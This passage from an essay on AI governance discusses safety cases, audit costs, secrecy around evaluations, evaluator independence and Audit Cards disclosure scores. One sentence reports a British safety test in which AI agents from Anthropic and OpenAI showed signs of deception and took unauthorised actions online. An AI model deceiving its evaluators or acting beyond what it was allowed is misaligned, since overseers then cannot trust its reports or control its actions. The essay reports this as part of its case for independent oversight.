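If a card's conclusion depends on four claims, and each is independently 95% likely to be true, the argument is only about 81% likely to hold (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). A reader who sees four reassuring sections could easily be more confident than that.

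Writing the argument down also shows what someone should check. A case that relied on Anthropic's filters would have needed evidence that they were on, which might have exposed the eleven-month gap sooner.

Safety cases are somewhat harder to compare than standardised cards, because two developers can argue for the same conclusion in quite different ways. They can also fail, as the Nimrod's did, when their writers settle on the conclusion before they begin. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, level 2 auditors would see unredacted safety cases and verify most or all of each one. Safety cases and outside audits work well together, because an auditor with an explicit argument to test can go straight to its weakest step.

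### Cost, secrecy and the auditors' own checklists

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies than for the rest. California's heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million audit would be 0.2% of that. It would take a much larger share of a small developer's revenue. Time may be a tighter limit than money, because Anthropic released seven models with cards in six months. At that pace, a level 1 audit of each would cost roughly $4 million to $8 million a year, and the auditors would often start on one model before finishing the last, which is one reason to audit the company's procedures as well as each new model. Brundage and colleagues also worry that if audits are voluntary, careful developers will pay for them and careless ones will skip them.

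Developers have real secrets to protect, but other industries have found ways to share theirs with outsiders. Before a merger, companies let small teams study confidential files in closed rooms, and an AI auditor could similarly work on the developer's premises. Software can also let an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried such software, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

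Secrecy about outside checks is also a problem. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but is not releasing it. If people can't see the standard, they can't tell what passing it means. Outside testing can also do harm. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes a British evaluation in which the agents took unauthorised actions online.

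Developers often choose who checks them, too. Brundage and colleagues report that companies can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to allowing independent evaluations will produce meaningful oversight.

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a template for the evaluators themselves. An audit card records who did an evaluation, what it covered, how they did it, what access they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators must also explain their choices, assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025 against this list, giving each item from 0 to 2:

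| Item | Average score |
|---|---|
| What the evaluation covered | 1.25 |
| How the evaluators did it | 1.15 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| How they were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

Seven of the 20 reports came from outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute. These averaged about 0.97 across all nine items, compared with 0.80 for the developers' own reports. Yet all seven scored 0 on how the evaluators were chosen and paid, the item that matters most to a claim of independence. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report by an independent evaluator could still score 0 on this item.

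Some evaluators have since become more open about their funding. Transluce, a nonprofit, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing directly from AI developers and had carried out no paid evaluations. The policy follows AEF-1, a standard that requires third-party evaluators to publish and implement rules on conflicts of interest.

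AEF-1 and Audit Cards are also checklists, but they should be less prone to the problems critics see in templates because they cover a few facts that anyone could name in advance, such as who paid and what the evaluator was allowed to see. A fixed list suits these questions much better than it suits a search for new dangers.

The auditors' list of dangers is a more serious weakness. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence, the last of which is missing from the California and New York laws. They compared their list with 300 recent AI incidents and found that it covered all of them except those that caused little harm or involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars. But incident databases record events, so they rarely capture slow changes. The paper deliberately leaves out the gradual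 loss of skills among people who rely on AI, which is what may have happened to the accountants. An auditor who kept strictly to the list would have no reason to look for the drop from 71% to 58%, though one who came across it could still report it.
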